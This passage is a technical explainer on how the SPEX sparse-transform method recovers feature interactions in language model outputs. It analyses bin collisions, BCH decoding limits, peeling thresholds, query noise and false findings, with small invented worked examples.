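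In the example, flipping "impress" turns the masks into 001, 100, 010 and 111, with scores of 2, −2, −2 and 4. Bin 11 is the sum of the coefficients for {never, fails} and {impress} before the flip, and the first minus the second after it. Both values are 2.5, so the coefficient is 2.5 for {never, fails} and 0 for {impress}. Bin 00 changes from −1.5 to 0.5, so the constant is −0.5 and the coefficient for all three words is −1.

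No masks are saved here, because the two sets of four together make up all eight. Shifts become useful when only one of the thousands of coefficients in a bin is large. That coefficient keeps its size under every shift, and the pattern of its signs shows which features are in its set. Scheibler, Haghighatshoar and Vetterli (2013), in *A Fast Hadamard Transform for Signals with Sub-linear Sparsity*, showed that n − b well-chosen shifts are enough when there is no noise. With 20 features and b = 8, that means 12 shifts to identify one coefficient among 4,096.

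SPEX uses more shifts than this minimum when n is small, because the other coefficients in a bin are never exactly zero and the extra shifts help correct errors. In their main setting, Kang and colleagues use 40 shifts plus the unshifted masks. Each of their three matrices gives 256 masks in 41 versions, for a total of 31,488 queries per input. Only 768 of these use unshifted masks, so nearly all the queries go to identifying what is in the bins.

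### Interference in each bin

With 20 features and b = 8, each bin contains 4,096 coefficients. With 100 features it contains 2^92, or about 5 × 10^27. But recovery depends on the energy of the coefficients in a bin and hardly at all on their number.

For a random M, any two different sets fall in the same bin with probability 1/2^b, because M maps their XOR to a uniformly random vector. With b = 8, each of the other coefficients therefore has a 1 in 256 chance of sharing a bin with the target coefficient. The cross terms in the squared interference average to zero over random shifts, so its expected value is the sum of the squares of the other coefficients, divided by 2^b. This holds for any number of features. Adding 1 to b halves the expected squared interference and doubles the number of queries.

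The table applies this to b = 8, leaving out the constant term, which an analyst can remove by subtracting the mean.

| Coefficient's share of the energy | Expected interference | Energy ratio | Size ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35% | 28 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 0.39% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.39% | 0.26 | 0.5 |

A coefficient with 1% of the energy has 2.6 times the energy of the interference but only 1.6 times its magnitude, which leaves little margin for reading the sign. A coefficient with 0.1% of the energy is usually below the interference.

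These averages over random matrices obscure a large difference between two kinds of spectrum. Suppose that half of the energy lies outside the coefficients the analyst is looking for. In one kind of spectrum, five coefficients hold that half, with 10% of the total each. They occupy at most five of the 256 bins in each set, so a given small coefficient has about a 2% chance of sharing a bin with one of them in any one set, and a chance of less than one in 100,000 of doing so in all three. They interfere with the small coefficient only in sets where they share its bin. The decoder can also identify the large coefficients easily and then subtract them.

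In the other spectrum, the same energy is spread over five million coefficients of equal size. Every bin of every set contains about 20,000 of them, and their sum has a typical energy of 0.2%, so a coefficient with 0.1% of the energy doesn't stand out in any bin. The decoder can't subtract the interference either, because no single coefficient in it is large enough to identify.

For real models, the unexplained variance gives a rough idea of this floor. Kang and colleagues' surrogates missed 7% of the variance on film reviews and 45% on DROP passages. If all of that were diffuse energy, the interference left after subtracting every recovered coefficient would be about 0.03% of the variance per bin on the reviews and 0.18% on DROP. The procedure would then miss many interactions in a DROP passage that would be large enough to find in a review.

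### How many large coefficients fit

Even with no diffuse energy, only a limited number of large coefficients can be recovered. *SPRIGHT* (Li, Bradley and colleagues, 2015), a noise-tolerant successor to the 2013 algorithm, explains the decoding with four features and four non-zero coefficients: 2 at 0100, 4 at 0110, 1 at 1010 and 1 at 1111. The first set of masks varies only features 3 and 4, so it groups coefficients by their last two digits. The second varies features 1 and 2 and groups them by their first two.

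In the second set, 0100 and 0110 share a bin with the value 2 + 4 = 6. In the first set, 0100 is alone in its bin. The decoder reads its value there and subtracts 2 from the shared bin, which leaves 0110 alone with the value 4. This process, called peeling, continues until every coefficient is found or every remaining bin contains at least two.

Whether peeling finishes depends on the average number of large coefficients per bin in each set, K/B, where K is the number of large coefficients and B the number of bins. Let p be the probability that, after some rounds, a coefficient still can't be read in either of two given sets. With three sets, Li and colleagues track it with this recursion:

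p_next = (1 − e^(−pK/B))²

The term e^(−pK/B) is the chance that a coefficient has no unpeeled companion in its bin in one set, so the squared term is the chance that it has a companion in both. The value of p starts at 1 and falls to zero if K/B is small, but gets stuck above zero if K/B is large. They calculate the limit as B = 0.4073K, or about 2.46 coefficients per bin. Scheibler and colleagues give 2.44.

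When each coefficient appears in three bins, recovery works up to 0.818 coefficients per bin, counting the bins in all three sets. Three sets of 256 bins, or 768 in total, can therefore resolve about 628 large coefficients. The constant is well established because, as *Invertible Bloom Lookup Tables* (2011) explains, the same process determines whether certain hash tables can list their contents. *Count-min sketch with variable number of hash functions* (2023) gives thresholds of 0.5 for two hashes, 0.818 for three and 0.772 for four. *Dense Peelable Random Uniform Hypergraphs* (2019) also gives 0.818 as the largest of these thresholds, so three sets make the best use of the bins.

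The failure above the limit is abrupt. Iterating the recursion for coefficients of equal importance gives these results for three sets of 256 bins:

| Large coefficients | Average per bin in each set | Share that peeling recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 2.0 | nearly all |
| 700 | 2.7 | 32% |
| 768 | 3.0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 7% |

The recursion is exact only for very large K, so with a few hundred coefficients the real transition is somewhat smoother. It also assumes that the decoder always recognises a bin with a single coefficient and that there is no other interference, so actual performance should be worse. The failure in the last row is silent, because a spectrum with 1,000 equally important interactions would produce a list of about 70 that looks like the output for a sparse spectrum but holds only 7% of the variance.

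### What the theorems assume

Both of the older algorithms come with a proof that recovery succeeds. The proofs rest on these assumptions, where N = 2^n is the number of masks:

| Assumption | Scheibler and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All but K coefficients | exactly zero | exactly zero |
| Size of K | a power of N below 1 | a power of N below 1 |
| Which sets have the K coefficients | any choice of K sets is equally likely | each set drawn independently and uniformly |
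| Sizes of the K coefficients | vary, with no exact coincidences | all equal, with random signs |
| Noise in the outputs | none | independent, Gaussian, fixed relative to the signal |

Both conclude that the probability of recovering everything approaches 1 as N and K grow. A neural network can violate all of these assumptions, but some violations matter more than others.

The first is the most serious. A network's small coefficients aren't exactly zero, and their combined energy sets the interference floor. The proofs have no such floor, because they treat everything outside the K coefficients as absent or as independent noise in the outputs.

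The condition on K, by contrast, is easy to meet, but meeting it doesn't ensure that a practical design will work. With 100 features, Li and colleagues' guarantee for three sets of masks covers up to N^(1/3), or about 10 billion, coefficients. It also requires the number of bins to grow with K, so 10 billion coefficients would need about 4 billion bins per set. A spectrum can be sparse by the theorem's standard and still far too dense for a design with 256 bins. The analyst also has to choose the number of bins before knowing K.

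The assumption that interactions are placed uniformly at random is false for most models people want to explain. A uniformly random subset of 100 features has about 50 members, while the interactions of interest have perhaps one to five. Li and colleagues call uniform placement essential to their analysis, though they say the analysis can be extended to other distributions.

Placement matters because, when K is small, each set of masks these algorithms use varies one block of features and holds the others fixed, as in the four-feature example. With 100 features and blocks of eight, 85% of pairs have no member in a given block, so their coefficients fall into the same bin. Coefficients for random sets of about 50 features would spread evenly over the bins, but those for small sets concentrate in a few.

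An AND interaction can cause the decoder to miss the whole spectrum. Suppose the model in the four-feature example responds only when features 1 and 3 are both present. The first set of masks always removes feature 1 and the second always removes feature 3, so the output is zero on every unshifted mask. The spectrum has four coefficients of size 1/4, at 0000, 1000, 0010 and 1010, which cancel in pairs in both sets. The decoder of Scheibler and colleagues skips any bin whose unshifted value is zero, so it would return an empty list.

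Shifts reveal the AND but don't change which coefficients share a bin, so no coefficient is alone in its bin and peeling can't start. Scheibler and colleagues call such a group a trapping set and show that trapping sets are rare when the coefficients are placed at random, but an AND always creates this one. An analyst who measured the mean separately could subtract the coefficient at 0000 and peel the rest, but neither algorithm includes that step.

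The random matrices in SPEX avoid these problems. Any two sets have the same 1 in 256 chance of colliding, whether they are small, large or nested. Kang and colleagues chose random matrices because they spread low-order sets roughly evenly. They also report that the original algorithm of Li and colleagues failed on every problem they tried, but they don't say why. The block design may be only part of the reason, since Kang and colleagues also changed the decoding.

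The remaining assumptions are that the coefficients are equal in size and that the noise is Gaussian and independent from mask to mask. Coefficients of equal size are about equally easy to find. In a network the sizes differ widely, and small coefficients can be lost in the interference while the large ones are recovered correctly. Li and colleagues say their method also applies to coefficients of arbitrary size, but they don't carry out the analysis. The noise model is convenient, but the errors in a language model's outputs may not follow it.

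The experiments in *SPRIGHT* don't test these departures. The main ones use synthetic spectra with up to 40 equal coefficients at random positions, the case the theorem covers. In the noise test, which uses 14 features, one of the two variants isn't really subsampling, because by the paper's formula it needs about 47,000 samples for 40 coefficients, nearly three times the 16,384 possible masks.

Kang and colleagues leave the theoretical analysis of SPEX to future work, so no theorem covers the algorithm that analysts now run on language models. They used three sets, following the older theory, and fixed b at 8 in all their experiments. The limit of 628 coefficients and the interference estimate still apply to SPEX because they follow from the way the masks sort coefficients into bins, but neither gives a probability that the list for a particular prompt is complete.

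## Decoding the bins: why interactions go missing and false ones appear

After the queries, SPEX has a short column of numbers for each bin, one per shift. It uses them to determine whether one coefficient dominates the bin and, if so, which set of features the coefficient belongs to and how large it is. It can miss a real interaction or report a set that has no effect. With the settings Kang and colleagues used, missing a real interaction is much more likely.

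### One bin, step by step

SPEX identifies the set k with an error-correcting code. In such a code, the sender adds check bits to a message, each the parity of certain message bits, and the receiver uses them to correct a limited number of errors. In SPEX the message is k, written as n zeros and ones. Each shift flips the features that enter one check bit, so the sign of the coefficient under that shift gives the value of the check bit. SPEX uses a BCH code, which can correct up to t wrong bits.

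The queries give only the check bits, not the message, so SPEX fills in n zeros for the message, as if the set were empty. Each feature in the set then becomes a wrong bit that the decoder must correct.

For example, a small code with eight check bits for the six words of the film review corrects two wrong bits. A 1 in the table means that the shift flips the word.

| Word | Shifts 1 to 8 |
|---|---|
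| Her | 1101 0001 |
| acting | 0111 0011 |
| never | 1110 0110 |
| fails | 0001 1101 |
| to | 0011 1010 |
| impress | 0111 0100 |

The check bits of a set are the XOR of its rows, so "never, fails" has 1111 1011. Suppose that a bin contains this pair with a coefficient of 2.5, plus some interference. The unshifted value is 2.9, and the eight shifted values are −2.2, −2.8, −2.4, −2.1, −2.7, 2.6, −2.3 and −2.9 (all invented). SPEX then takes these steps:

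1. It divides each shifted value by the unshifted one. This removes the sign of the coefficient itself, which would otherwise reverse every bit when the coefficient is negative.
2. It writes 1 for each negative ratio and 0 for each positive one, which gives 1111 1011.
3. It puts six zeros in front and searches for a valid word that differs from the result in at most two places. The word for "never, fails" differs in exactly two, the places of the two words.
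4. It checks that the set belongs in this bin, that is, that Mk = j.
5. It compares the eight values with the sign pattern of the set. Measured as a cosine, which is 1 for a perfect match, the agreement is 0.99, and SPEX requires more than 0.9.
6. It estimates the coefficient by averaging the eight values after undoing the signs, which gives 2.5.
7. It subtracts the coefficient from the bin that contains the set in each of the three groups of masks, then goes through the affected bins again until nothing new appears.

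If several bins yield the same set in one round, SPEX averages their estimates.

If interference changes the sixth value from 2.6 to −0.3, the bits become 1111 1111. This is three places away from the word for "never, fails" and more than two from every other valid word, so decoding fails. If interference instead changes the first value from −2.2 to 0.3, the bits become 0111 1011. This is still three places from the right word but only two from the word for "acting" alone, so the decoder returns "acting" and attributes the difference to an error in the fifth sign.

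The later checks would probably reject "acting", since it may not belong in the bin and its cosine is only 0.66. The pair "never, fails" has a cosine of 0.91 and would have passed the test, but the decoder didn't propose it. The test only checks sets that the decoder proposes.

Kang and colleagues also use Chase decoding, which considers the sizes of the ratios as well as their signs. A ratio near zero has an uncertain sign, so the decoder also tries the most likely alternative sign patterns. This recovers the pair when the sixth sign is wrong, because the sixth ratio is the smallest of the eight. It doesn't help when the first sign is wrong, because the published procedure stops at the first pattern that decodes, before either check, and here that pattern decodes to "acting".

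For inputs of 93 to 215 features, SPEX uses 40 check bits and t = 5. Any two valid words of this code differ in at least 2t + 1 = 11 places. Kang and colleagues print this inequality in reverse.

### The ceiling at order five

Kang and colleagues prove that decoding recovers a set of features if the order of the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. If the sum is greater than t, a decoder of this type can't recover the set, because it never returns a word more than t places away from the bits it receives. With t = 5, a pair can be recovered with up to three wrong signs out of 40, while a set of five features can be recovered only if every sign is right.

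A set of six features exceeds the error allowance even when every sign is correct. Chase decoding doesn't help, because it revises only the check bits and the six wrong bits are in the message. A larger coefficient doesn't help either. SPEX would miss the interaction even if the model's output were exactly the parity of those six features, with no noise or other interactions.

Kang and colleagues describe t as an approximate bound on the order and say they chose 5 because most orders they encounter are lower. Raising t to 10 would require up to 80 shifts instead of 40, and so nearly twice as many queries.

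High-order coefficients can also interfere with the decoding of others, because SPEX can't subtract a coefficient that it can't decode. An AND of eight features has 256 coefficients of equal size, and 37 of them, which account for about 15% of the variance, have order 6 or more. These would remain in up to 37 of the 256 bins in each group of masks, where they could hide other coefficients of similar size.

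### Two strong coefficients in one bin

Suppose two sets share a bin and both have a coefficient of 2.5. On about half of the 40 shifts they have the same sign and add up to 5 or −5. On the other half they cancel, and the sign depends only on interference. About ten signs will be wrong for either set, twice as many as the decoder could correct even for an empty set. Even if the decoder proposed one of the two sets, its cosine would be about 1/√2 = 0.71, so the 0.9 test would reject it. SPEX recovers the two coefficients only if another group of masks puts them in different bins.

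With opposite signs, 2.5 and −2.5, the unshifted values cancel as well. The divisor in the first step is then almost zero, and the interference determines its sign. A wrong sign reverses all 40 bits. The small divisor does no other harm because it scales all the ratios equally and doesn't change which look least certain.

If the bin contains two coefficients, 3 and 2, the larger one determines the sign on every shift, so the decoder identifies its set without error. But its cosine is only 0.83, so SPEX discards the correct answer. The larger coefficient has to be at least 2.06 times the smaller one to pass the cosine test.

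Two given sets share a bin in at least one of the three groups of masks only about 1.2% of the time, so a single collision rarely matters. ANDs are an exception because their coefficients are all the same size and collide at the same time. If the matrix M maps any non-empty subset of an AND's features to zero, every coefficient shares its bin with at least one other of the same size. For an AND of five features, this happens in 12% of random matrices, and in all three matrices at once only 0.16% of the time. For an AND of eight features, the figures are 71% and 36%. If a model's answer depends on eight sentences being present together, there is therefore about a one in three chance that no bin can be decoded, unless the analyst subtracts the mean first.

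### Diffuse interference

Interference from very many small coefficients acts like random noise in each bin. Its expected energy is 1/256 of the energy SPEX hasn't yet subtracted. A coefficient that is weak compared with this noise gets wrong signs, and its cosine falls. The table gives the chance that each step succeeds in one bin with 40 shifts, assuming the interference is Gaussian and independent across shifts. The decoding columns leave out Chase decoding.

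| Share of remaining energy | Wrong signs expected | Decodes, order 1 | Decodes, order 3 | Decodes, order 5 | Cosine above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3% | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.4 | 99% | 98% | 63% | 82% |
| 1% | 2.2 | 89% | 60% | 10% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 5.1 | 35% | 9% | under 1% | under 1% |

For single features, the cosine test is the main obstacle. A feature with 1% of the energy decodes correctly in 89% of bins, but the test rejects nearly all of these correct answers. Even with three bins to try, the chance of finding the feature is at most about one in five. For sets of five features, the decoder is often the obstacle, because one wrong sign loses the set.

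A cosine of 0.9 means that one coefficient holds 81% of the energy in the bin, about 4.3 times the energy of the interference. With 256 bins, that coefficient has about 1.6% of the remaining energy. The remaining energy shrinks as SPEX subtracts coefficients, so it can find weaker ones in later rounds. It stops when every coefficient left is too small compared with the rest.

This gives a rough lower limit on the size of the interactions SPEX can report for a given input. The surrogates left 7% of the variance unexplained on the film reviews and 45% on the DROP passages. If all of that variance was diffuse, an interaction needed about 0.12% of the total variance to be listed for a review and about 0.75% for a DROP passage.

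### Wrong sets and what they do to other bins

Interference rarely decodes to a set, because the code has 2^40 possible patterns of check bits and only a small fraction of them are within five places of a valid word. A random pattern decodes to some set about 0.8% of the time with 215 features and about 0.04% of the time with 100. With 215 features, 768 bins of pure interference would therefore produce about six wrong sets. Each has a 1 in 256 chance of belonging in its bin, so the check that Mk = j would let one through in about one pass over the bins in 40. Even if all 768 bins decoded to wrong sets, the check would let through only about three.

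Chase decoding raises these numbers because it gives every bin more chances to decode. Kang and colleagues don't state how many patterns they try. At 215 features, with 64 patterns per bin, about one wrong set per pass would get through the bin check.

The cosine test removes almost all of these. In a bin of pure interference, the sizes of the values vary from shift to shift, so even if all 40 signs matched a set perfectly, the cosine would typically be about 0.80 and would exceed 0.9 in only about one in a thousand cases.

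A bin with one strong coefficient is a more plausible source of false findings, because its values are nearly equal in size. Suppose the true set has d features and the decoder returns a different set of at most five. Valid words differ in at least 11 places, so the sign patterns of the two sets must differ on at least 6 − d shifts. For a true pair, that is at least four of the 40 shifts, so the two patterns have a cosine of at most 0.8 and the wrong set should fail the cosine test. If the true set has six or more features, the patterns can be identical on all 40 shifts. The cosine test would then accept the wrong set, and only the bin check could reject it. This is also rare. With 100 features, a parity of six would lead to an accepted false set in roughly one bin in a million.

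If SPEX accepts a wrong set from one bin, the error spreads to others. SPEX subtracts the set's reported value v from the set's bins in the other two groups of masks. Those bins contain no such coefficient, so the subtraction leaves a false coefficient of −v in each. If one of them also contains a real coefficient of similar size, each coefficient keeps the other from being detected.

If the two bins were quiet, the next round of the published loop decodes both to the same set with the value −v. SPEX adds this to its estimate, which becomes zero, and restores the original contents of all three bins. Bin A then yields the false set again. The published procedure sets no limit on the number of rounds, so an implementation needs one, and whether the false coefficient appears in the list may depend on the round in which the loop stops.

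A correctly identified coefficient causes much less trouble. The error in its estimated value is about one-sixth as large as the interference, because the estimate averages 40 shifts. At the 0.9 limit, this error is about 8% of the coefficient, so subtracting the estimate leaves less than 1% of the coefficient's energy.

No theorem gives the rate of these errors in SPEX. Li and colleagues bound three kinds of mistake for their own algorithm: rejecting a bin that has one coefficient, accepting a bin that has none or several, and accepting the wrong set. They prove that the chance of any mistake goes to zero as the problem grows, so their guarantee covers only runs in which every bin decision is right. With 100 large coefficients and 768 bins, the proof allows for up to 76,800 decisions. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake could still be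 as high as 8%.

Their bound on the probability of accepting the wrong set is also uninformative at this scale, because it counts all 2^100 subsets of 100 features and falls below 1 only with more than 560 random shifts per bin. SPEX can work with 40 shifts because its decoder considers only sets of five or fewer features.

### What SPEX changed in the 2014 algorithm

Kang and colleagues started from Li and colleagues' 2014 algorithm and report that the original failed on all the problems in their paper. Besides the random matrices, they changed almost every step of the decoding. The left column of the table follows Li and colleagues' longer 2015 account, which includes two variants of the algorithm.

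| Step | Li and colleagues | SPEX |
|---|---|---|
| Sets it can identify | any order | up to five features |
| Finding the set | majority votes, or a general error-correcting code | BCH code with a limit of t |
| Sign of the coefficient | pairs of shifts, or repeated unshifted masks | one unshifted value |
| Accepting a bin | leftover energy below a limit set by the known noise level | cosine above 0.9 |
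| Value of the coefficient | plus or minus one known size | average over the shifts |
| Queries for 100 features and 256 bins | 15.4 million or 307,200 | 31,488 |

The rule for accepting a bin is a likely reason for the original's failure. Scheibler and colleagues, who assumed no noise, accept a bin only if every ratio to the unshifted value is exactly 1 or −1. Essentially no bin would pass on a neural network, whose small coefficients are never exactly zero. Li and colleagues allow for noise but assume that its level is known and the same in every bin. In a network, most of the disturbance comes from other coefficients and varies from bin to bin. If the noise limit is too low, the algorithm rejects every bin, and if it is too high, the algorithm accepts bins that hold several coefficients. A test based on a cosine doesn't require a noise level.

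SPEX takes the sign of a coefficient from a single unshifted value, which has a 5% chance of giving the wrong sign for a coefficient with 1% of the energy. The older design in Li and colleagues uses more than one value. One variant queries the unshifted masks n times and takes a majority vote, which works if each repetition brings fresh noise. A network without randomness returns the same number for the same mask, so repeating the query would not reveal the error. The other variant avoids this problem by comparing many pairs of shifts, but it requires the 15.4 million queries.

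### Which settings favour which error

Lowering the cosine threshold reduces missed interactions but lets in more false ones. At 0.95, a coefficient would need about 3.5% of the remaining energy to be accepted. At 0.8 it would need only 0.7%, but interference alone also reaches a cosine of 0.8 when its signs happen to match a set. Below 0.8, the test would no longer reject sets that decode by chance. At 0.7, it would also accept many bins that contain two equal coefficients.

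The number of bins affects both kinds of error in the same direction. Kang and colleagues also ran SPEX with b = 4 and b = 6, which is much cheaper:

| b | Queries for 93 to 215 features | Remaining energy a coefficient needs | Chance that a wrong set passes the bin check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,968 | 21% | 1 in 16 |
| 6 | 7,872 | 6% | 1 in 64 |
| 8 | 31,488 | 1.6% | 1 in 256 |

They report that even with b = 4, SPEX often explained more variance than linear and second-order models. This is possible when a few coefficients hold most of the energy, because SPEX can subtract the largest and then find the next. If the spectrum had many medium-sized coefficients, SPEX would recover far fewer.

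Raising t lets SPEX decode higher-order sets and correct more wrong signs, but it requires more queries. It doesn't help with single features that already fail the cosine test. Trying more patterns in Chase decoding recovers more weak high-order sets but produces more wrong candidates, which makes the threshold more important.

With b = 8, t = 5 and a threshold of 0.9, nearly all of these calculations predict omissions. The measured results are consistent with this. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several articles, using sentences as features. For inputs of 8 to 15 sentences, SPEX explained 87% of the variance on average. Even 14 sentences have only 16,384 possible masks, fewer than the 21,504 queries in the design, so a complete transform would have been exact and needed fewer queries. Except at 15 sentences, then, the missing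 variance was due to the method, not a shortage of queries. On film reviews of 8 to 15 words, SPEX explained essentially all the variance, so the loss depends on the task.

For inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, SPEX explained 67% of the variance, while a regression on all sets of up to three sentences explained 72%. SPEX could have reported any of those sets. With these settings, missed sets are a better explanation for the gap than false ones, although the gap alone can't distinguish them because both lower R².

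### What a regression refit can repair

Kang and colleagues' published algorithm ends with the decoder's own coefficient estimates. An analyst can then keep the list of sets and refit their coefficients by least squares on all the queries. This improves the estimates for correctly identified sets, because the fit uses all three bins that contain each set and separates coefficients that share a bin. It can't recover a missing interaction, because the regression includes only the sets on the list.

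A refit on the same queries only partly removes a false coefficient. For a set on the list, the least-squares estimate is roughly the average of the estimates from its three bins. If a misleading bin put the set on the list, that bin still gives v and the other two give about zero, so the refitted coefficient is about v/3. The estimate improves further only if the list also contains the coefficient that caused the mistake, because the regression can then assign the effect to the right set.

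New random masks don't have this problem. They weren't used to select the set, so the estimate for a set with no effect is zero on average. With 10,000 new masks, its typical error is at most about 1% of the standard deviation of the model's output, which is small enough to expose most false coefficients that passed the 0.9 test.

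## How noise in the model's output limits recovery

The calculations so far assumed exact outputs, so the only disturbance in a bin came from the model's other coefficients. In practice, a query often returns f(m) plus an error, which affects every coefficient the analyst estimates.

### Where the noise comes from

Sampling is usually the largest source of noise. A chat model normally picks each word at random according to its predicted probabilities, so the same masked prompt can produce different answers. If the value function scores one sampled answer as right (1) or wrong (0), the score's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a right answer. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people. It answered wrongly 92.1% of the time, so the score of one sampled answer has a standard deviation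 of 0.27. They avoided this noise by using the difference between the model's log-probabilities for "True" and "False".

Log-probabilities for the same prompt can still vary slightly from one request to the next. A server groups requests from many users into batches, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can change the last digits of a floating-point sum. In a long generated answer, a difference this small can change one word and then the text after it.

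Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, causes a different kind of error. Kang and colleagues used 8-bit quantisation when they ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on their question-answering tasks. The rounded weights are the same for every query, so they replace f with a slightly different function but don't make the output random. The difference between the two functions probably varies irregularly from mask to mask. This matters only when explaining the original model, since the quantised model's outputs are exact for the quantised model.

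Accuracy on a small question set is also deterministic if the model always gives its most probable answer. But each question counts as right or wrong, so a tiny change in the model's probabilities either flips an answer or has no effect. Suppose 12 of the 120 history questions in the attention-head experiment are close calls that flip irregularly as heads are removed. If each question's score has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the questions flip independently, the flips cause variation in accuracy with a standard deviation of √12 × 0.5/120 = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. An irregular function has a dense spectrum, so this variation adds a tiny amount to nearly all of the 2^96 coefficients. If the heads' regular effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, about 8% of the variance in accuracy would lie in coefficients too small to find.

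### Telling query noise from dense structure

Sampling and serving produce query noise, which changes when the analyst repeats a query, while quantisation and rounding produce dense structure, which is part of f and stays the same. Both cause errors in a surrogate's predictions, and the analyst can't tell them apart by querying each mask only once.

Repeated queries can be used to estimate the noise level. The analyst picks, say, 200 masks and queries each one twice. Subtracting the two outputs for a mask m cancels f(m) and leaves the difference of two independent errors. This difference has variance 2s², where s is the standard deviation of the noise, so half the average squared difference estimates s². With 200 pairs of roughly Gaussian errors, the estimate is accurate to about 10%.

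Suppose that the outputs have a variance of 1, the surrogate fails to explain 0.45 of it on new masks, and the repeats give a noise variance of s² = 0.05. Noise accounts for 0.05 of the unexplained variance, and the other 0.40 is the surrogate's error in approximating f. The repeats don't show whether that 0.40 comes from many small coefficients, a few missing interactions or errors in the reported coefficients. Noise also limits the R² that any surrogate can reach on noisy outputs.

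This works only if the two queries are independent. If a server returns a stored answer, or both runs use the same random seed, the difference will be zero even when the noise is large. Sending the repeats at different times, mixed in with other queries, reduces this risk.

### The detection limit

Suppose the analyst queries N random masks and receives y(m) = f(m) + e(m), where the errors e(m) are independent with standard deviation s. The natural estimate of a Fourier coefficient is the average

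F̂(k) = (1/N) Σₘ (−1)^(m·k) y(m)

The noise adds an error to each estimated coefficient, equal to the average of N output errors, some with their signs flipped. The output errors are independent and centred on zero, so flipping signs doesn't change their spread, and the average has variance s²/N and standard deviation s/√N. The set k affects only which signs flip, so this standard deviation is the same for every coefficient, whatever its order.

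SPEX uses 21,504 masks for inputs of 12 to 36 features, which gives an error of s/147. The limit improves slowly, as these designs from Kang and colleagues show:

| Features | b | Masks | Error in each coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–36 | 4 | 1,344 | s/37 |
| 12–36 | 8 | 21,504 | s/147 |
| 93–215 | 8 | 31,488 | s/177 |
| 974–1,992 | 8 | 43,008 | s/207 |

This limit includes only query noise. The part of f that the surrogate leaves out also adds error to the same average, and if its variance is D, the total error is about √((D + s²)/N). Repeating each mask r times reduces the noise but leaves fewer distinct masks, so for a fixed number of queries Q the error becomes √((rD + s²)/Q). With D = 0.40, s² = 0.05 and 21,504 queries, the error is 0.0046 without repeats and 0.0088 with four queries per mask. Repeats are useful for measuring the noise, but new masks are better for reducing its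 effect.

SPEX can't find coefficients as small as s/147, because it has to identify each set from a single bin. The noise has its own spectrum, with an expected energy of s²/2^n in each coefficient. Li and colleagues show that these noise coefficients fall into bins by the same rule as the model's. With 256 bins, each bin collects 1/256 of them, so every bin value has an error of s/16. To pass the cosine test at 0.9, a coefficient must be about 2.06 times this error, or roughly s/8. In the design with 31,488 masks, s/8 is more than 20 times the error of the final estimate. SPEX can therefore accurately measure the coefficients it finds, but it misses many others that it could measure with the same queries.

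Li and colleagues prove that, for their algorithm, noise raises the number of queries only by a constant factor, which depends on the ratio of the variance of f to s². The result relies on the number of bins growing with K, the number of large coefficients. If K equal coefficients share the variance, each has 1/K of it. The noise energy in each bin also falls as 1/K when the number of bins is proportional to K. SPEX keeps 256 bins, so it tolerates less noise as K rises. Considering noise alone, the noise variance could be up to six times that of f for 10 equal coefficients to pass the cosine test, but only up to 60% of it for 100 coefficients and 12% for 500.

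### False findings by chance

An error of s/√N is small for one coefficient, but a search considers many. If the noise is Gaussian, a coefficient whose true value is zero has a 0.27% chance of being estimated at more than three standard errors from zero. The table gives the expected number of these false findings at several thresholds, assuming every true coefficient is zero.

| Sets considered | Number of sets | Above 3 | Above 4 | Above 5 |
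|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singles and pairs, 100 features | 5,050 | 14 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Up to five of 20 features | 21,699 | 59 | 1.4 | 0.01 |
| Up to five of 100 features | 79 million | 214,000 | 5,000 | 46 |

Any fixed threshold lets through false findings once the list of candidates is long enough. With 79 million candidates, keeping the chance of any false finding to at most 5% requires a threshold of about 6.2 standard errors, which is 0.035s with 31,488 masks. The threshold rises to only 7.8 standard errors for the 8.3 trillion candidate sets of 1,000 features, so a strict threshold remains practical. However, it removes real coefficients that fall below it. Those just above it also tend to look too large, because the search reports them mainly when noise has pushed them up.

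Kang and colleagues give the same reason for not comparing each bin with every set it could hold, saying this would be "likely to identify many spurious correlations". The SPEX decoder avoids the problem by proposing only one set per bin, but a method that scores every pair or triple has no such filter.

Re-estimating the selected sets on new masks also allows a lower threshold. If the search returns 150 sets, only those 150 need testing, and a threshold of 3.6 standard errors keeps the chance of any false finding at about 5%.

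### Why Möbius coefficients suffer more

Möbius coefficients are often easier to read than Fourier coefficients, but they are more sensitive to noise. To compute the coefficient for a set S directly, the analyst queries the model on every subset of S, with all other features removed. The inclusion–exclusion formula then adds the outputs for subsets missing an even number of members of S and subtracts the rest. For "never, fails" in the invented review, this gives 2 − (−2) − (−2) + 0 = 6.

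A set of d features has 2^d subsets, so the formula combines 2^d noisy outputs without dividing by their number. The variances add up to 2^d × s², and the error is 2^(d/2) × s:

| Order | Outputs combined | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4s |
| 2 | 4 | 2s |
| 5 | 32 | 5.7s |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32s |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1,024s |

A Fourier coefficient is an average over all the queries, but the direct formula for a Möbius coefficient sums only a few of them. Querying other masks therefore doesn't reduce the noise in a Möbius coefficient computed this way.

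The two errors can't be compared directly, because an AND of ten features with weight w has Fourier coefficients of size w/1,024. Each coefficient exceeds an error of s/147 once w is above 7s, whereas w must be above 32s to exceed the error of the direct Möbius estimate.

Deterministic irregularities grow in the same way. If rounding shifts each log-probability by about 0.05 in an irregular pattern, an order-10 Möbius coefficient will shift by about 1.6. Repeating the queries would give the same shift. It is part of the true coefficient of the measured function, but it comes from rounding rather than any joint use of ten features.

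Fitting AND terms to random masks avoids the direct formula, but very few masks carry information about a high-order AND. An AND of ten features, for example, is active on about 21 of 21,504 random masks. ANDs also overlap, so the AND of four features and the AND of the same four plus a fifth have a correlation of 0.70 over random masks, whereas two different parities have a correlation of zero. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, say that this overlap, which they call coherence, rules out standard compressed sensing, the usual theory for recovering a sparse signal from few measurements.

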